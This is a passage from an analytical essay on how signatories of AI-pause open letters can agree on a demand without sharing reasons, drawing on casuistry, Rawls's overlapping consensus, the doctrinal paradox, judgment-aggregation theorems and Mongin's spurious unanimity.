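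Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, argues that casuists rely on principles without noticing. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, facts alone can't show that the second person ought to donate. We also need a value premise, such as that everyone ought to help others survive in this way. Similarly, nobody can use one case as a model for another without some idea of which similarities matter. Beauchamp adds that the older casuistry declined after 1650 because its practitioners could easily justify opposite conclusions.

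His argument about logic is sound, but it doesn't show that people must agree on a value premise before they agree on a case, because two people can reach the same answer from different premises. The *Belmont Report* doesn't refute Toulmin either, since the Commission had already made recommendations about research on fetuses, prisoners and children when the report appeared. All these witnesses also had a method to defend. Toulmin and Jonsen wanted to revive casuistry, while Beauchamp had helped to draft the *Belmont Report* and had co-written the standard textbook on the use of principles in medicine.

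The two accounts are compatible if they refer to principles at different levels. A Catholic can respect persons because God made them, and a humanist because they can direct their own lives, but both will insist on informed consent. On this reading, the commissioners agreed on their recommendations and on three fairly general principles, and disagreed only about the reasons for those principles. That is more agreement than Toulmin's remark suggests, and much more than the signatories of the pause letter had.

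### Would the agreement survive a change of fortune?

The political philosopher John Rawls asked how a free society can last when its citizens will always have different religions and moral outlooks. He hoped for what he called an overlapping consensus, in which each group supports the same basic principles of justice from its own convictions. Legal Theory Lexicon gives the example of Catholics who base those principles on their natural law tradition, while secular humanists affirm them on other grounds. Sunstein was interested in how people who disagree about abstractions can agree on particulars, and he notes that Rawls was more interested in the reverse.

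Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a modus vivendi, an arrangement like a treaty between two rival states. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would harm its own interests, and would break it if it grew strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, the parties believe in the terms themselves, so none of them has a reason to abandon the terms if it gains power.

The same question applies to someone who signs a letter, who might or might not still hold its conclusion if the balance of advantage shifted. Suppose an AI company that is a year behind its main rival endorses a pause. Two years later it has overtaken the rival, and its managers announce that a pause is unnecessary. The company's earlier support looks like a modus vivendi, but its managers may also have learned something about how safe their systems are. We therefore have to ask whether the company would have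 changed its mind if its position had changed but the evidence had not.

Coalitions that trade support for each other's causes can easily fail this test. If a government passed a law protecting teachers' jobs, a teachers' union in such a coalition would have little reason to keep campaigning on superintelligence, unless its members had come to care about that issue for its own sake.

Some signatories fail the test without being selfish. Benjamin distinguishes consensus from compromise, in which people endorse a common position that is more or less at odds with their own view. His example is the Warnock Committee, a British inquiry of the 1980s into human fertilisation and embryology. Some people believed that an embryo has the same moral status as an adult, which would rule out research on it, while others put great weight on the medical benefits. The majority recommended allowing research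 only in the first 14 days after fertilisation. Anyone at either extreme who accepted this might later try to move the limit. Similarly, James Koppel signed the pause letter but wanted no systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all. He would presumably have dropped the six-month pause, for moral reasons, as soon as a permanent ban became possible.

A modus vivendi can be useful. States have kept treaties for decades because neither side saw an advantage in leaving. If a letter's supporters want one decision within a few months, their interests need to coincide only until somebody makes it. Rawls set a higher standard because he was thinking about constitutions, which have to last for generations. His standard also suits proposals such as a lasting prohibition on superintelligence, because the company or country closest to building it would have the strongest motive to leave. Coalitions on AI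 have already lost members in ways that support this.

### When people agree only on the words

People can also sign the same sentence but mean different things by it, in which case their agreement is merely verbal.

Sunstein discusses a 1964 law in which Congress forbade employers to discriminate on the basis of race. Years later, the Supreme Court had to decide whether a programme that favoured Black applicants broke that law. "Discrimination" can mean any difference in treatment or only treatment that comes from prejudice and hostility, so a dictionary does not settle the question. If half the legislators had meant one and half the other, they would have agreed on the wording of the law without agreeing on what it prohibited.

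Sunstein thinks that Congress had not considered such programmes. If so, its agreement was real but incomplete, because the legislators had not yet reached the question that might have divided them. The agreement would have been verbal on this point only if each of them already had an answer and assumed that the others shared it. The result was much the same for the judges, but the difference matters to a drafter. She can discover a verbal agreement before publication by asking people what they mean, but asking cannot reveal opinions that nobody has formed yet.

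The easiest way to check whether signatories agree on a conclusion is to describe a possible outcome and ask each of them whether it would satisfy the demand. For example, Stuart Russell's reading of the *Statement on Superintelligence* left out the need for public support. If a company built a provably safe system that most of the public opposed, it would meet the demand on Russell's reading but not on the statement's actual wording.

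The same test works for the word "slow". Grace Atwood of Anthropic defined slowing down as moving effort towards safety. If the leading laboratories doubled their safety teams but released new models as fast as before, she could say that they had slowed down. David Clyde of OpenAI, who wanted a slowdown soon, would probably disagree. The difference will matter if anyone uses the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked for.

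The important question is whether an outcome would meet the request, not whether the signatory would be happy with it. Koppel would have been unhappy with a pause of exactly six months, but he would have agreed that the laboratories had paused. He and the other signatories understood that part of the text the same way but wanted different things to happen after the pause.

### Working together without the same reasons

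Sociologists and philosophers of science have found that people can cooperate well with little agreement. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of an early twentieth-century zoology museum in Berkeley. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment, its patron wanted to preserve a record of California's disappearing wildlife, and the trappers who supplied animals wanted money or something to trade. They all worked with the same specimens, maps and standard forms. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, which each group can use in its own way but which remain stable enough for everyone to recognise them as the same thing.

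A joint statement can also serve as a boundary object. A regulator may use it as a reason to hold a hearing, and a researcher may use it to raise a worry with her employer. The museum's collaborators did not need to agree on why a skin mattered, but the trapper had to record where and when he caught the animal, or the skin was useless to the director. A joint letter similarly needs a precise demand. If the demand is vague, signatories who already differ in their reasons agree on very little.

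The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has a stricter idea of what a group can share. In her view, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to accepting it as a body, even if some of them don't personally believe it. This is often called joint acceptance. Each member then owes it to the others not to contradict the group's belief when speaking as a member, and may expect a rebuke if they do. Gilbert also suggests that such beliefs help explain why some ideas become deeply entrenched in individual scientists' minds. Andersen (2017) agrees with this suggestion, and has debated with her whether science involves collective beliefs at all.

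Joint acceptance describes an expert panel fairly well but doesn't fit most open letters, because the signatories make hardly any commitment to each other. Gary Marcus, for instance, broke no obligation when he publicly criticised parts of the pause letter. At most, the signatories had jointly accepted the letter's demand, and some of them rejected even that.

Fields differ in how far a scientific paper's authors must agree. In the HPS Podcast episode *Haixin Dang on 'Disagreement in Science'*, Dang, a philosopher, explains that some medical journals want every author to endorse the results, while large physics collaborations ask only that nobody object. When one such collaboration announced that it had observed neutrinos travelling faster than light, some members wanted more tests first and refused to sign the paper. The result turned out to be wrong.

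In *Do Collaborators in Science Need to Agree?*, Dang argues that collaborators don't need to agree broadly on why their shared conclusion is true. A group can be justified in asserting something as long as its members are justified in disagreeing about the reasons. Suppose three economists conclude that villages can manage a common pasture without outside control. One relies on field studies, another on laboratory experiments and the third on computer models, and each has sensible doubts about the other two methods. If they had to agree on one justification, they would have to discard good evidence. Dang thinks this diversity of reasons is valuable and that collaborators should maintain it.

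Dang's condition is demanding, though. In her example, each economist has examined the others' evidence and has a good reason for trusting her own more. Most signatories of an open letter have never discussed their reasons with each other. Some of their disagreements would surely meet Dang's standard, but others may exist only because nobody has pointed out a mistake. Her argument therefore gives more support to a letter whose signatories know each other's reasons and still differ than to one whose signatories have never discussed them.

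### The next case

The main objection to agreement without shared reasons is that it can't guide the next decision. Beauchamp makes this point about casuistry, and Sunstein considers a similar one on behalf of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A judge who treats one case like another must rely on some principle, and should test that principle against further cases until she has something like a general theory. If the judges never agreed on the principle, each will extend the decision to new cases differently.

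The pause letter illustrates the difficulty. Suppose three of its signatories share the demand and each has one main fear. After six months, somebody makes a series of proposals for ending the pause:

| Proposal | Fears disinformation | Fears mass unemployment | Fears loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume with no new conditions | No | No | No |
| Resume, but keep new systems inside the laboratories | Yes | Yes | No, because a system could escape from a laboratory |
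| Resume once companies can reliably label everything their systems produce | Yes | No | No |
| Resume once researchers can prove that systems obey their operators | No, because propagandists are operators too | No | Yes |

The signatories are united against the first proposal but not the second. The second is plausible, since it resembles the ban on wide deployment that Marcus had proposed.

Sunstein replies to Dworkin that judges can decide cases without a full theory. They compare cases, use low-level principles and accept earlier decisions as fixed, even those they dislike. He concedes that this leaves parts of the law inconsistent, and that comparison works less well outside the law, where people may have no settled precedents to start from. Signatories have no such precedents. Nobody has to treat the pause letter as one, and its signatories are free to argue about it from the beginning.

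Shared principles often fail to settle the next case either. In 1991 the ethics committee of the American network that distributes organs for transplant agreed on three principles: medical benefit, fairness and respect for patients' choices. It also agreed to give benefit and fairness equal weight. The subcommittee drafting the document then split three to two in a straw vote on whether alcoholics who had stopped drinking should compete equally with other patients for scarce livers. The committee published arguments for both sides instead of an answer. Beauchamp himself says that principles are abstract and leave considerable room for judgment, so people have to make them more specific before they can use them.

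How much the objection matters depends on what the text is for. It matters little for Szilard's petition, which concerned one weapon in one war. It matters much more for a text that officials will have to apply for years, such as a prohibition with conditions for lifting it. Benjamin describes a case of this kind, a report on access to health care by another American bioethics commission in the early 1980s. The commission's staff wanted to speak of a right to care, but most commissioners did not, so they agreed to say that society had an obligation to provide access. The philosopher Baruch Brody complained that the commissioners had avoided the underlying questions about justice and so had failed to offer a coherent approach. Benjamin thinks a group this deeply divided does better to state its differences than to hide them behind a shallow agreement.

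People can state their different reasons and still reach a joint decision. US Supreme Court justices who agree with a ruling for different legal reasons can write concurring opinions, and those who disagree can write dissents. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, recommends that scientific groups without a consensus likewise publish a minority report beside the majority's. She cites the fourth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors could not agree on how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea levels. They left that contribution out, and the projected rise was well below what scientists later observed. If they had published their competing estimates, readers would at least have known whether the agreed figure was likely to be too high or too low.

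The Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 laboratories that tested whether smiling makes people happier, included both supporters and critics of the theory. It promised in advance to publish any substantial dissent as a supplement. Members were able to describe their disagreements in the main text, and none needed the supplement, but they reported that the promise had made them more confident about taking part. Bright, Dang and Heesen (2018) used a looser rule for their own joint paper, and confirmed only that at least two of the three supported each proposition. This rule lets a group publish despite some disagreement, but propositions with majority support can contradict each other.

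Stating reasons separately would help whoever later has to apply a joint statement. An official deciding whether to end a pause, for example, could see which signatories would accept labelling and which would not. But people may not use the option even when they have it. From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health ran a programme of expert panels on disputed medical questions and allowed minority reports throughout. The panels delivered more than 160 reports, but according to Dang only three minority reports appeared. The experts may nearly always have agreed, or most of those who disagreed may have preferred not to put it in writing.

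## Can every signatory be consistent while the group is not?

Under the two-out-of-three rule that Bright, Dang and Heesen used for their joint paper, a group can contradict itself even though each member is consistent. Legal scholars noticed the problem in courts, where several judges have to answer connected questions and then give one verdict.

### A court that contradicts itself

Suppose someone sues for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, give an example with three judges:

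| | Was there a contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No judge has made a logical mistake. But if the court announced all three majority opinions, it would tell the defendant that he broke a valid contract and is not liable for breaking it. Kornhauser and Sager call this the doctrinal paradox.

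The court can avoid the contradiction in two ways. If the judges vote on the premises (the questions about the contract and the breach) and work out the verdict from the results, the defendant loses. If they vote only on the conclusion, he wins. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, recommend that judges choose between these methods by a "metavote", after discussing such things as whether the outcome or the rationale matters more and how serious the consequences are. This works if judges care about the method for its own sake. If they care only about who wins, Y and Z will choose to vote on the conclusion, and the result will be the same as if the court had voted only on the verdict from the start.

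### The impossibility theorem

The same thing can happen to scientists. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the political theorist List describes three experts who advise a government on climate change. One believes that emissions are above a critical threshold and that exceeding it will cause significant warming. Another accepts only the claim about present emissions, and the third accepts only the claim about their effect. A majority accepts each claim, and together the claims imply significant warming, but a majority does not expect it. The philosopher Philip Pettit named the general problem the discursive dilemma.

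One might hope that a cleverer procedure than majority voting would solve it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that none can, if we want the procedure to meet four conditions:

- It works for every combination of opinions that the members could hold, provided each member is consistent (universal domain).
- It gives every member's opinion the same weight (anonymity).
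- It treats all claims alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same answer (systematicity).
- The group ends up with a rational set of opinions. It accepts either a claim or its negation, never both, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

The theorem holds for any group of two or more people who have to judge two separate claims and whether both are true. The proof for three people starts with Ann, who accepts claims P and Q, Bob, who accepts only P, and Carol, who accepts only Q. Each claim has two supporters, as does the statement "P and Q are not both true", which Bob and Carol accept. Since the procedure treats all people and all claims alike, it must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group rejects both P and Q, but rejecting the third statement commits it to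 accepting them.

For a larger group with an odd number of members, List and Pettit add pairs of people whose opinions cancel out. In a group with an even number, half the members can accept that both claims are true while the other half deny it, and the procedure then has to give the same answer to "both claims are true" and to its negation. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin 2018) describes the theorem as the first of many similar results.

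A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. Judges who vote on the premises give up systematicity, because they settle the premises by counting votes and the conclusion by logic. They also have to agree on which claims are the premises, which List and Pettit note people often disagree about. For example, someone may be more confident that AI should slow down than she is of any particular reason for it, and may revise her opinion of the reasons to fit that conclusion.

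Organisers of open letters usually give up two other conditions. They let a few drafters decide what the text contains, which violates anonymity, and they leave many questions unanswered, so the group's opinions are incomplete. A letter doesn't have to settle every question, though List and Pettit doubt that most groups could manage with only the claims that nearly everyone accepts, because they would rarely decide anything. If each signatory is consistent and accepts every sentence, the text cannot contradict itself, since one person can believe all of it. The pause letter lacked this guarantee because several of its signatories rejected parts of it.

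Majority voting can also work if people's opinions line up. Suppose one person fears only misinformation, a second also fears that AI will concentrate power, and a third fears both of these and loss of control. The majority accepts the dangers of misinformation and concentrated power but not loss of control, which is the second person's view. List proved that majority voting always works for an odd number of people if they can be lined up so that, for every claim, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. It can fail when each person fears something the others dismiss.

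### Three reasons for slowing AI

A campaign to slow AI could have three equal blocs of supporters. Each bloc accepts a different one of three reasons for slowing AI and rejects the other two. They all agree that any one of these reasons would be enough to justify it, and that there are no others.

| | Loss of control? | Misinformation? | Concentrated power? | Slow AI down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
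| Bloc 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bloc 2 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bloc 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on each question | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 | Yes, 3 to 0 |
| Answer that follows from the votes on reasons | | | | No |

If the campaign votes on the conclusion, it unanimously supports slowing AI. If it votes on the reasons, it rejects all of them and has to oppose the slowdown that every member wants. If there might be other reasons to slow AI, the campaign could support a slowdown without contradicting itself, but it still couldn't name a reason that most of its members believe.

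List gives a similar example of a legislature in which everyone wants to protect a natural habitat, some for its beauty and others for its wildlife, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. When they try to write a declaration of why it deserves protection, a majority rejects each wording.

The campaign could write that at least one of the three dangers is serious enough to justify slowing AI. All three blocs believe this, and the claim has substance, since anyone who thinks all three dangers are trivial would have to reject it. But an official who read it would not know which danger to address.

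The economist Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, studied how often a vote on reasons can overturn a unanimous conclusion. In his example, a court should award damages only if the defendant had a duty to take care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Each of three judges rejects a different premise, so none of them would award damages. But each premise passes two to one, so a court that votes on the premises awards damages. The AI example reverses this case, because one reason is enough there, while Nehring's court needs all three.

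The campaign can solve its problem by lowering its threshold and adopting any reason that at least a third of its members accept. If every member accepts at least one of three reasons, at least one reason must have the support of a third of them, so the campaign will always have a reason to slow AI when its members unanimously want to. The drawback is that the campaign would officially hold three reasons, each of which two thirds of its members reject. A drafter does much the same when she lists every danger that a sizeable group of signatories worries about.

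Adjusting the bar doesn't work for more complicated decisions. Suppose three people think AI should slow down only if at least two of four dangers are serious. All three think mass unemployment is serious, and each also thinks one of the other three dangers is serious, a different one for each person. They all want a slowdown, but if they vote on each danger by majority, only unemployment passes and the group decides against a slowdown. With the bar at one third, all four dangers pass and the group decides on a slowdown. But if each person thought only one danger was serious, again a different one each, three dangers would pass at that bar and the group would decide on a slowdown that nobody wanted.

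Nehring proved that no other threshold would help. If there are four or more possible reasons, and a decision requires more than one of them but not all, any procedure that settles each reason separately will sometimes overturn a unanimous conclusion, unless one person decides everything. People do combine reasons this way when thinking about AI. Robert O'Callahan, for example, counted several social problems together as grounds for a pause.

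But he does not conclude that groups should always follow a unanimous vote. Suppose two partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner thinks the events have chances of 90% and 10%, and the other thinks the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 9%, just below the 10% needed to break even, so neither wants to invest. But if they average their estimates, they get 50% for each event and a 25% chance of success, well above the break-even point.

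If the money is their own, Nehring thinks there is a strong case for respecting their shared wish not to invest, because he sees "no need for legitimation without contestation" in matters of self-interest. But if they are trustees for a child, their wishes don't matter in themselves, and they may be right to act on the combined estimates. The signatories of a letter about humanity's future are more like the trustees, so their unanimity alone does not settle the matter. His argument also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's judgments, but most signatories have never compared theirs.

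### Spurious unanimity

Economists often rely on the Pareto principle, which in its simplest form is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better for society. Philippe Mongin, a French economist and philosopher, objected that people may share a preference for opposite reasons. He called this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, which he wrote in 1997 and published much later (Mongin, 2015).

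Mongin imagines a poor, traditional country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and visitors that the old way of life ends, which they would welcome. The others love the old way of life, expect little traffic and want the bridge for convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but he thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to pay for it.

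A numerical example shows how differences in belief and in value can cancel out. Two people consider a pause in AI development. Person 1 thinks that progress will probably be fast, in which case a pause would buy time to make AI safe. If progress stalls, she thinks a pause would only hold back useful products. Person 2 expects progress to stall, in which case he thinks a pause would save people from a lot of unreliable software. If progress is fast, he thinks it would delay new medicines. The figures compare a pause with no pause:

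| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that progress is fast | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a pause if progress is fast | +10 | −12 | −1 |
| Value of a pause if progress stalls | −12 | +10 | −1 |
| Expected value of a pause | +7.8 | +7.8 | −1, using the averages above |

Person 1 expects a pause to be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8. Person 2 expects the same value, since he thinks there is a 90% chance that progress will stall. So both would sign a letter asking for a pause. But someone who averaged their beliefs and their values before calculating would get −1 and advise against a pause.

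The −1 also means that if the two people discussed their forecasts and settled on 50%, each would expect a pause to do slightly more harm than good, and both would withdraw their support. Person 1 supports a pause only if she thinks the chance of fast progress is above about 55%, and Person 2 only if he thinks it is below about 45%, so no shared forecast would lead both to sign. Whichever way progress goes, one of them will find that the pause did more harm than good by their own standards.

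Mongin claims that the agreement between Person 1 and Person 2 doesn't oblige an observer to support the pause or to oppose it. An observer who supports it needs her own reasons, and will have to side with one of the two people. The pause is still a good idea if Person 1 is right about both the forecast and the values, and Person 2's reasons don't make it a worse one. Mongin's claim also doesn't imply that either person was foolish to sign, because he assumes throughout that people are rational and can defend their preferences.

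He does not average probabilities, and he gives an example in which doing so goes badly wrong. Two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even (none or two) or odd (one). Someone who has drawn a white ball will assume that the other ball was black, and answer "odd". If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew a white ball, so the total is two, which is even. Averaging their opinions would still favour "odd". If they had heard each other's answers, they would have worked this out themselves.

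Such cases are common in theory. Mongin shows that, in the standard model of rational choice, if two people assign different probabilities and also rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they would be spuriously unanimous on infinitely many possible choices. This result doesn't show how often people face those choices when they sign a letter. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident of winning, though they can't both be right.

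Mongin's definition covers any unanimity without shared reasons, including that of the three blocs who want to slow AI. But their agreement is much more robust, because although they disagree about which danger is real, they agree that any one of the dangers would justify a slowdown. If Bloc 1 turned out to be right about loss of control, the other two blocs would still want to slow AI. Their agreement would end only if all three were wrong. An organiser could find out which kind of agreement she has by asking potential signatories whether they would still sign if they came to share the others' view of the facts.

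In another version of Mongin's bridge example, everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make people's lives more convenient. One group supports it to end the old way of life and puts up with the convenience, while the other supports it for the convenience and puts up with the loss. Mongin thinks an observer still has no reason to follow them. His conclusion is less convincing here, because both groups know what they will get and learning more about the bridge's effects won't change their minds. The organisations behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration may have a bargain of this sort, and it is hard to see why that should count against them.

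### Does a group that writes "we" owe reasons?

So a group sometimes has to choose between a conclusion that all its members accept and a set of reasons that would lead it to a different one. List compares two deliberately extreme views of what the group should do.

On what he calls the minimal liberal account, a group should vote only on the conclusion, meaning what to do, and let its members keep their reasons private. This extends Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreements beyond the courts. Once people agree to protect a habitat, they gain nothing by also voting on why. They would probably fail to agree, and might do harm by trying. A legislature that declared it was protecting the habitat out of respect for God's creation could alienate an atheist who would otherwise have happily supported the policy.

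On the comprehensive deliberative account, a group must decide on its reasons as well, and defend them in public. Otherwise a majority might act on a passing mood. List draws two demands from the work of Pettit and Dworkin: a group should be able to justify its actions when challenged, and its judgments should fit together across different questions and over time. We expect both of any sensible person, and on this view we should expect both of groups. This leads naturally to a vote on the premises.

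People who want groups to deliberate can still choose between two ways of voting. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, points out that members could debate the premises together and then each vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let the results determine the conclusion.

Voting on reasons also gives people an incentive to misreport what they believe. In the example of the three blocs, Bloc 2 could secure the slowdown by voting that loss of control is a serious danger, although it does not believe this. That claim would then pass by two to one, and the group would endorse the slowdown. Some signatories of the pause letter, including Moshe Vardi, did something similar when they put their names to reasons they rejected. A letter's stated reasons may therefore have less real support than its demand.

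The minimal liberal account is more persuasive for a letter that makes one request. The President could have done what Szilard's petition asked without knowing why each signatory cared. But drafters who write "we" when giving reasons invite readers to hold every signatory to those reasons. If most signatories reject a reason, it would be more honest to leave it out or to write that some of them hold it.

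A standing organisation has to answer for the positions it takes over time, taken together. List and Pettit mention a learned academy that wants a voice in politics, and a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September the party has to vote on whether to cut other spending. A majority may well vote against those cuts, and the party then can't keep all three promises without borrowing, though each had majority support. *On the many as one*, a reply to Kornhauser and Sager, also discusses how far public bodies should speak with one voice and act with one mind.

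The Future of Life Institute is in a similar position, since it published both the pause letter and the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Someone who signed only one of them does not have to reconcile it with the other, but the Institute chose the words of both, so it can fairly be asked how its requests fit together.

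## How much does a list of signatures show about whether the conclusion is true?

Most readers of an open letter can't check its arguments, so they look at who signed. Agreement among the signatories is a reason to take a conclusion more seriously, as it is when several doctors agree on a diagnosis, but it doesn't prove the conclusion correct. Signatures are also evidence only about facts. A demand to pause AI for six months is neither true nor false, and whether a pause would do more good than harm depends partly on what one values. A researcher may know far more than the reader about how AI systems behave, but no more about how much safety is worth.

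### Reasons that add up

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that safeguards on AI are falling behind the technology. She then learns of evidence that is twice as likely to appear if they are falling behind as if they are not. This doubles her odds from 1:1 to 2:1. Two more pieces of evidence of the same strength raise the odds to 8:1, a probability of 89%. This calculation requires the pieces to be independent, meaning that, whether or not safeguards are falling behind, seeing one piece doesn't make the others more likely.

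A reader should be 89% confident in the conclusion if three signatories each rely on a different piece of evidence, but only 67% confident (odds of 2 to 1) if all three rely on the same study. She should stay at 67% even if a thousand people signed because of that study.

Experts from different fields can have nearly independent reasons for the same conclusion. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* summarises a WIRED article from autumn 2026 in which most of the experts thought that safeguards were not keeping up with AI. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety researcher, feared catastrophic failures if companies put language models into nuclear operations. The biologist Steph Guerra worried that AI could help people make pathogens, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor that it could give hackers a temporary advantage. If Kapoor were wrong about hackers, Guerra's worry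 would be as strong as before. But Khlaaf also complained that people discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, so she would probably not accept every colleague's reason for concern.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a second person's agreement adds weight to a claim only if she is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Boaz Miller discusses this test in *When is consensus knowledge based?*. Followers who believe whatever their guru believes fail the test, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Ricardo Baeza-Yates also fails it, because he signed the pause letter for the publicity even though he thought its request and reasons were both wrong, so his signature should not make anyone more confident that a pause was a good idea.

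Miller objects that Goldman's test undervalues discussion. Scientists who argue with each other become less independent, but they also find each other's mistakes, and large groups can divide up work that nobody could do alone. So if three researchers have examined the same study critically and found nothing wrong, a reader can be more confident in its conclusion than the 67% she would be if all three had taken it on trust.

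### When signatories reject each other's reasons

In the earlier example of a campaign to slow AI, each of three blocs completely accepted one reason and completely rejected the other two. People are rarely that certain, so suppose instead that each bloc gives its own reason a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two a probability of 0.1. Assume also that the reasons are independent, that any one of them would justify slowing AI, and that there are no others.

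Each bloc then puts the chance that all three reasons are false at 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 16%, so each gives the conclusion about 84%. A reader might adopt this figure, since all three blocs agree on it. But she could instead average the three blocs' probabilities for each reason. Each average is one third, because one bloc gives the reason 0.8 and the other two give it 0.1. The chance that all three reasons are false is then (2/3)³, or about 30%, which leaves about 70% for the conclusion.

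Neither figure is a mistake. They answer to different ideas of how the blocs might be wrong:

| What the reader assumes | Probability of each reason | Probability of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| One bloc has the right figures for all three reasons, but she doesn't know which bloc | 0.8 for one, 0.1 for the others | 84% |
| On each reason separately, any bloc is as likely as another to have the right figure | 0.33 | 70% |
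| Each bloc knows its own subject best | 0.8 | 99% |
| Each bloc exaggerates its own subject | 0.1 | 27% |

The last two rows matter most in practice. People who study misinformation may give loss of control a low probability only because they have never looked into it, and then the reader should listen to the specialists in loss of control. But people may also choose to study a danger because they were already inclined to overrate it, and then the reader should listen to everyone else. She can't tell which is the case from a list of names, because all four rows are consistent with the same unanimous letter.

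Without further information, 70% is the better starting point, because the 84% figure depends on one bloc being right about everything, and expertise in one danger rarely extends to unrelated ones. It also helps to know whether the blocs have heard each other's evidence. If they haven't, their low figures for each other's reasons may only reflect ignorance and could rise after a good discussion. If they have and still disagree, the reader has less reason to expect those figures to rise.

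### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

Miller argues that a reader who has no other way of checking a claim may believe it because researchers agree on it when shared knowledge is the best explanation of their agreement. There are usually other possible explanations. The researchers may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time from a broken watch. They may all share a prejudice without noticing it. Or they may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth, such as a wish to fight a common enemy.

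He gives three conditions that together make shared knowledge the best explanation, each of which a group can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Social calibration: the researchers use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts.
2. Apparent consilience of evidence: their view rests on varied lines of evidence that all seem to agree.
3. Social diversity: the people who hold the view come from socially varied backgrounds.

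The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo shows how a group can fail the calibration test. According to research Miller cites, delegates reached a consensus document partly by leaving terms such as "reproductive rights" open to interpretation. Physicists do better with quantum mechanics because they all use the same mathematics, even though they disagree about what it implies about reality. Miller would therefore credit them with shared knowledge only of what the mathematics predicts. People can meet his conditions without agreeing on everything, as long as the reader trusts only what they agree on.

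The pause letter does well on diversity and badly on calibration. James Koppel's argument rested on a small chance that everyone dies, and Alan Winfield's on careless engineering and the treatment of content moderators. It is hard to think of a standard of evidence that would have settled which of them had the better case. "Pacing the Frontier" has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its signatories work on similar systems and use similar terms, but nearly all of them work for a handful of companies.

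The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argued that if a large and varied group agrees without coercion, and its members don't share an interest or a bias, then the most likely explanation for their agreement is knowledge. The philosopher Miriam Solomon had already argued that scientists have often agreed because different biases happened to lead them to the same conclusion. Tucker rejected this explanation, but Miller thinks his objections fail.

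Tucker's argument is even weaker for open letters. Suppose ten groups each have a different bias and no knowledge, and each has a 50% chance of favouring a slowdown. All ten would favour it only once in 1,024 times, so if they all did, one should look for a better explanation than chance. But an organiser needs signatures only from the groups that agree with her letter. On average, five of the ten will favour a slowdown by chance, which is enough to give her an impressively varied list of supporters.

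### The people who did not sign

Organisers publish the names of those who signed, but almost never the names or number of those who declined. In Miller's examples of consensus, nearly the whole field agrees. Only a few scientists deny that HIV causes AIDS, for instance. An open letter, however, may have a thousand signatories from a field of tens of thousands.

For "Pacing the Frontier" there is at least Andrew Trask's rough count, mentioned earlier and reproduced by Zvi. Trask found 1,095 signatories among 26,259 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or about 4%. He took the staff numbers from LinkedIn profiles, which are often out of date and include sales and catering staff as well as researchers. He also seems to have counted signatories from anywhere in Google but divided by a number far too small for Google as a whole, so DeepMind's own share may be even lower than he calculated.

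The other 96% can't all have refused. If the organisers asked 1,500 people, 73% of them signed, but if they asked 20,000, about 5% did. The published list would look the same in both cases, though the first would show strong support among those asked and the second very little. Organisers could settle this by stating how many people they invited.

Zvi thinks the letter shows "unmistakably" that many employees of the leading companies expect AI research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might happen. The claim about what they expect is fairly well supported, since more than a thousand people signed a text about companies that could be close to automating their research. The claim that they are terrified is too strong, because the signatories endorsed a cautious request and some of them said they were not alarmed. Still, the letter refutes the claim that only outsiders worry about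 losing control of AI, since even a small share of worried staff is enough to disprove it.

Signers' employers make the signatures harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders signed, and its staff signed at three times OpenAI's rate and five times Google's. Anthropic's signers may know something the others don't. But the company has also long attracted people who worry about AI, and a junior employee takes little risk by signing a letter her chief executive has signed. A signature is stronger evidence when the signer's employer opposed the letter, because she had more reason to keep quiet. Zvi notes that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its employees may all have disagreed with the letter, or they may have worried about their jobs.

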